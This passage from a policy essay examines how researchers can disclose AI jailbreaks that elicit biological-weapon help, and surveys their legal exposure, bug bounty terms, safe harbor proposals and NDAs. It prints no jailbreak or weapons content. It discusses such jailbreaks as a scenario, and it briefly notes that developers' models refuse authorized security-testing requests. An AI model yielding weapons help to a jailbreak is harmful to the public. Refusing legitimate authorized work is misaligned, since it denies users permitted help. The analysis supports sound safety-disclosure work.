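Take again the researcher whose jailbreak gets several companies' chatbots to help with a biological weapon. The parts of the finding call for different arrangements:

| Material | Who needs it | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Which models failed, how badly, and whether the developers have fixed them | Everyone | Public summary |
| The jailbreak | Developers of affected models, and later researchers who study safeguards | Staged notice, then a custodian |
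| The dangerous answers | A few specialists who judge their accuracy | Reading without a copy |
| The specialists' scores and reasons | Other developers and reviewers | Private annex |

The Forum's channel could quickly get the jailbreak to its six members, and the agreement explicitly covers both jailbreaks and dangerous biological capabilities. But the researcher would depend on a member to pass the jailbreak on, and would have to contact the other affected developers separately. The developers also couldn't use a shared fix like the DNA companies' software. Each has to adjust and test its own safeguards, so each needs the full method.

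IBBIS's approach would suit the jailbreak once the developers had blocked it. Researchers could then apply to study why it had worked.

The same approach would make the answers too easy to obtain. People who build DNA screening software need altered sequences as examples of what their software misses, but hardly anyone has a comparable reason to want a chatbot's weapon instructions. A developer that needs such text for testing can produce it privately with an unprotected model, as Anthropic did to grade its bounties. The custodian should refuse requests for copies by default and let a specialist read the answers only to settle a particular question, such as whether they would help a novice.

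That specialist's verdict would be less certain than the result of a test of screening software, because nobody can safely try out the instructions. Two specialists should read the answers separately and record their reasons before discussing them, so that the annex shows any disagreement.

No existing body is obviously suited to handle the whole finding. CERT/CC knows how to reach many developers at once, while IBBIS has a committee that can judge biological risks. They could divide the work, with CERT/CC passing on the jailbreak and IBBIS arranging for specialists to read the answers, so that neither would hold both. IBBIS might be willing, since Alexanian said it was already discussing similar access schemes with other people who hold hazardous findings about AI and biology. She also said she wanted to make it easier for AI developers to warn, before publishing, the people who need to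 respond.

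## Whether finders are protected by law and free to speak

A researcher who gets a chatbot to help with a biological weapon has probably broken its terms of service. The company could close the researcher's account or sue, and laws on weapons information might also apply. Developers authorize such tests mostly in private programmes whose participants agree to keep the results confidential, so a researcher who wants to speak freely about the results usually has to test without permission.

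### What a finder risks

Losing an account is the most likely penalty. An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" a violator's access. A researcher who loses access also can't check whether the company fixed the flaw. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, companies' policies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. Anthropic's exception for authorized security research is in the part of its policy on computer attacks, so it doesn't help someone testing for weapons advice.

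The terms can also prohibit harmless research. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that terms often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". The researcher who sent 500 pairs of invented loan applications to a bank's assistant might have broken such a rule, although nothing in the results was dangerous.

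Computer-misuse laws forbid accessing a computer without authorization, and a company could argue that breaking its terms ended the authorization. Copyright law restricts bypassing technical locks on protected works, and a company could argue that its safeguards are such locks. A Justice Department policy protects good-faith security research, and CyberScoop reported that HackerOne has asked the department how the policy applies to AI. Someone who tests a model for bias or weapons advice may not count as a security researcher.

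Possessing evidence of an AI flaw is rarely a crime. The main exception is child sexual abuse images. For weapons information, the legal risk comes mostly from sharing it.

### What US law forbids people to share about weapons

Section 842(p) of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to teach, demonstrate or distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The ban applies only if the person intends the information to help with a federal crime of violence, or gives it to someone knowing that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

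Congress began work on the ban after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when a recipe for a similar bomb appeared online within hours, and passed it in 1999. The bill took three Congresses, partly because of concerns about free speech. The Supreme Court allows the government to punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to incite imminent crime and are likely to succeed, and instructions for a bomb don't fit that test neatly.

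A researcher who emails a dangerous answer to the developer so that it can fix the model is distributing weapons information, but has neither the intent nor the knowledge that the crime requires. Sending the same answer to someone who has talked about planning an attack could well be a crime. Posting it on a public website to embarrass the company would be reckless, but probably not a crime under this section unless prosecutors could prove that intent or knowledge. Good-faith finders therefore face little risk under the section, which also does little to stop careless ones.

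The law on nuclear weapons information is stricter. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that the Atomic Energy Act classifies certain nuclear weapons information from the moment anyone creates it, even if they work it out from public sources. Someone who communicates or receives it commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have "reason to believe" that somebody will use it to do so. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb that a writer had pieced together from interviews and public material, and the judge temporarily barred publication. In Zhang and Henderson's reading, the judge inferred the "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a finder who extracts nuclear design details from a chatbot can't rely as safely on good intentions.

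Export controls can apply even when a finder has no intent to help a criminal. According to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), a tester in Washington may need a licence to send results to a British colleague in California, because US rules treat sharing with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A first licence can take a month or more. The Commerce Department waives the requirement for some biological information going to 43 mostly allied countries, but the State Department's stricter rules on military agents have no such waiver. An independent finder would seldom know the nationality of everyone at the developer who might read a report.

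Both sets of rules exempt some information that is already public, but confidential test results generally don't qualify. A finder may therefore need a licence to send a model's dangerous answer to just one company, even though repeating facts from a textbook doesn't require one. Bloomfield and colleagues also worry about a Commerce Department rule against assisting weapons development anywhere in the world. They think testing whether a model will describe weapons work should not break this rule, but they want the department to confirm this.

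### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

In its bug bounty terms of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The programme covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks and harmful content are "out of scope", though Anthropic asks people to email reports of them with enough detail for it to reproduce them. Anyone is therefore welcome to report a weapons jailbreak, but on a plain reading Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the person who does.

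The separate disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) closed in May had this gap too. It excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and contained almost the same legal promise.

Finders must also comply with all applicable laws at all times. This is reasonable to ask of someone looking for leaked passwords, but a biologist who isn't sure whether export controls apply needs the promise more and can't be sure of qualifying for it. The terms are more generous about flaws that affect several companies. Anthropic says it will never try to restrict finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organizations.

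OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time. In the announcement, OpenAI says that "jailbreaks are out of scope for this program" and refers people interested in biological risks to private campaigns. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A weapons jailbreak might qualify, but a researcher can't know that before testing. The announcement doesn't describe any legal protection.

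Both companies therefore exclude weapons jailbreaks from their public programmes and run invitation-only programmes for them. This is reasonable, because an open invitation would encourage thousands of strangers to extract weapon instructions. But the companies could still promise not to punish anyone who finds such a jailbreak uninvited, stops once the problem is clear and reports it privately.

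### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for AI research. A company that adopts it waives, within limits, any terms of service that would interfere with good-faith research. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, and to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else takes legal action. Good faith means testing in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to make the system or its users safer.

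HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies and researchers, says that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. Anthropic's use of "sole determination" is hard to reconcile with this advice. The field for the AI safe harbor is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May terms, and the terms don't mention that safe harbor.

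The statement doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether it protects people who test if an AI will help with them. A careful test could meet the statement's definition of good faith. But adopting the statement doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could adopt it while excluding jailbreaks. A sentence naming these tests, with rules on when to stop and how to send the results, would make clear whether they are protected.

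The promise not to report a researcher might also conflict with a company's other commitments. Anthropic, for example, has told the US government it will notify officials of significant jailbreaks. A company that made both promises could describe the jailbreak without naming the finder, but officials might ask for the name.

A company's promise not to pursue researchers binds only that company. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models needs a promise from each, and a prosecutor or an export-control agency could still take action.

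### Proposals for wider protection

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers voluntarily commit not to sue good-faith researchers who follow established disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's post of the same title, both commitments would cover every kind of output that a company's terms prohibit. That would include help with weapons. This breadth is useful to finders, but it would put rude language and pathogen instructions under the same rules, and pathogen instructions need tighter limits on what a tester may collect and share.

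Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wanted the US government to support safe harbors for researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for safe harbors against lawsuits and account suspensions, and suggests that developers write them into contracts before any law passes. Researchers would have to show that they had met set conditions, and someone could judge this after the test. The requirement would stop people from using "research" as an excuse, but researchers would still be somewhat unsure of their protection when deciding whether to begin a test. The conditions would also determine whether weapons tests qualified.

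Bloomfield and colleagues address weapons directly. They propose exceptions to the export rules so that approved organizations can test models with foreign specialists. The organizations would screen staff, keep records for the government and undergo audits, and the specialists would come from low-risk countries. The exceptions would help an evaluator like SecureBio, but almost no one who works alone.

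State legislatures have done less to protect researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, published it on 24 August. Four of the bills had become law by then, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills regulate large developers and create no new offence for researchers, but none has a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized security research that uses an advanced AI model.

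The review is about people who use a model to test other systems, such as a penetration tester who has Claude sort the results of a network scan. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing an attacker from a tester hired by the system's owner. California's law covers attacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. This excludes tests directed by a person but could include an authorized test by an AI agent working alone.

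Michigan's bill and California's law apply only to disasters. Michigan's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, California's is more than 50, and both also cover damage over $1 billion. Ordinary security tests come nowhere near these thresholds. Disclose.io worries that developers will respond by refusing more requests that look like hacking, though it labels this an inference. That is plausible, but developers were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills, so it would be hard to tell how many more refusals the laws caused.

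Connecticut law defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. A developer may still refuse to help with the test, because the definition doesn't require developers to treat authorized users differently from unauthorized ones.

| Protection | What a finder gets | Tests for help with CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
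| Anthropic's bug bounty terms | No legal action, if Anthropic accepts the finder's good faith | Excluded; invited testers have a separate programme |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Possible payment | Jailbreaks excluded; private programmes for biology |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | No legal action by the adopting company, limited exemption from its terms | Unclear |
| The 2024 voluntary proposal | No legal action or account closure | Covered |
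| *Frontier AI Auditing*'s proposed safe harbor | The same, if the finder meets set conditions | Unclear |
| Bloomfield and colleagues' export exceptions | No separate licence for each transfer | Covered, for approved organizations |
| The ten state bills | No safe harbor for AI-assisted security research | Not covered |

### What a nondisclosure agreement should cover

The best argument for NDAs is that the criminal law is weak here. Section 842(p) probably wouldn't apply if a bounty participant published a working jailbreak and a set of pathogen instructions out of spite or carelessness. An NDA lets the developer enforce silence, and makes it more willing to let outsiders test its safeguards. IBBIS asks for a similar promise of confidentiality before it releases sequences that got past DNA screening.

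The objection is that finders must promise to keep too much secret. The NDA for OpenAI's biology bounties covers "findings" and "communications", which would include an email from the company saying that it did not plan to fix something. Anthropic's bug bounty terms have a milder version of the same problem. The company supports a finder's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but finders may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can, and the terms set no deadline for that confirmation. If a repair is slow or fails, Anthropic therefore controls when the public can hear about it, even though the news would embarrass the company.

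A narrower agreement could keep only the technical content confidential, including the prompts, the answers, the steps to reproduce them and any private details of the safeguards. The finder would still be free to say that they reported a flaw, when they reported it, how severe they thought it was and whether the developer has fixed it.

Suppose a participant reports a universal biology jailbreak on 1 March, and the developer announces a fix on 20 March. On 10 April the participant tries the jailbreak again and it still works. An NDA like OpenAI's would let the participant tell only the developer, while the narrower agreement would let them announce that a serious biology flaw reported on 1 March remained after the announced fix. Journalists and regulators could then ask the developer about it without anyone publishing the method.

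Attackers could read the announcement too, so the agreement could delay any statement about an unfixed hazardous flaw for 30 days, unless attackers were already using the flaw.

Developers might object that a finder could exaggerate a flaw and leave them unable to reply without revealing confidential details. An independent expert who had read the report could confirm or correct the severity rating. The finder should also state the basis for the rating, such as a published scale, and repeat the test before saying that a repair failed. The developer must not be able to prevent that retest by closing the finder's account.

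The agreement should also let the finder send the full details to other affected developers through a secure channel, and to an agency with authority over the danger. Other researchers couldn't check the finding from the four facts alone and would need something like the IBBIS scheme, but the public would at least know how the developer had handled the report.

Anthropic already accepts looser terms than these for one dangerous subject, since its programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no NDA.

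### How much legal fear deters reports

Researchers have said for years that legal uncertainty discourages them. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* includes its authors' first-hand accounts of these effects. In a talk of the same title, Longpre said people feared breaking the terms of service and losing their accounts, and that companies had in fact cut off researchers' access. He added that some worried about their job prospects at those companies, which no safe harbor would fix.

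This is good evidence that the fear exists and has some basis, but weak evidence of how many reports are never made, because it comes mostly from people campaigning for protection and nobody has counted the tests that researchers abandoned. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, and they blame missing reporting channels as well as missing legal protection. A researcher who doesn't know where to send a report may not make one, even with a perfect safe harbor.

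Jailbreaks keep appearing on social media, so some people are clearly not deterred. The fear may mostly discourage academics and professionals, who have careers to protect, while anonymous hobbyists carry on. That would be a particular loss in biology, where hobbyists are less likely to recognise a dangerous answer.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for weapons tests, where the law seems to have changed what researchers do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally violate national security laws or treaties. Partly for this reason, they often test AI help with harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, though safety would be a good reason to do so even if the law were clear. Bloomfield and colleagues report that OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 about "regulatory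 roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but an obstacle that troubles a company with its own lawyers is likely to be worse for an academic working alone.

HackerOne could provide better evidence because companies choose whether to adopt its AI safe harbor. It could compare the number of valid reports each programme received before and after adoption with the numbers at similar programmes that didn't adopt it. The comparison would have to account for any companies that raised their payments or advertised the programme at the same time. It would also miss most weapons tests, which take place in private programmes. A confidential survey could cover those by asking biologists and security researchers whether they had dropped a particular test or report in the past year, and whether the reason was the law, the terms of service, an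 NDA or something else.
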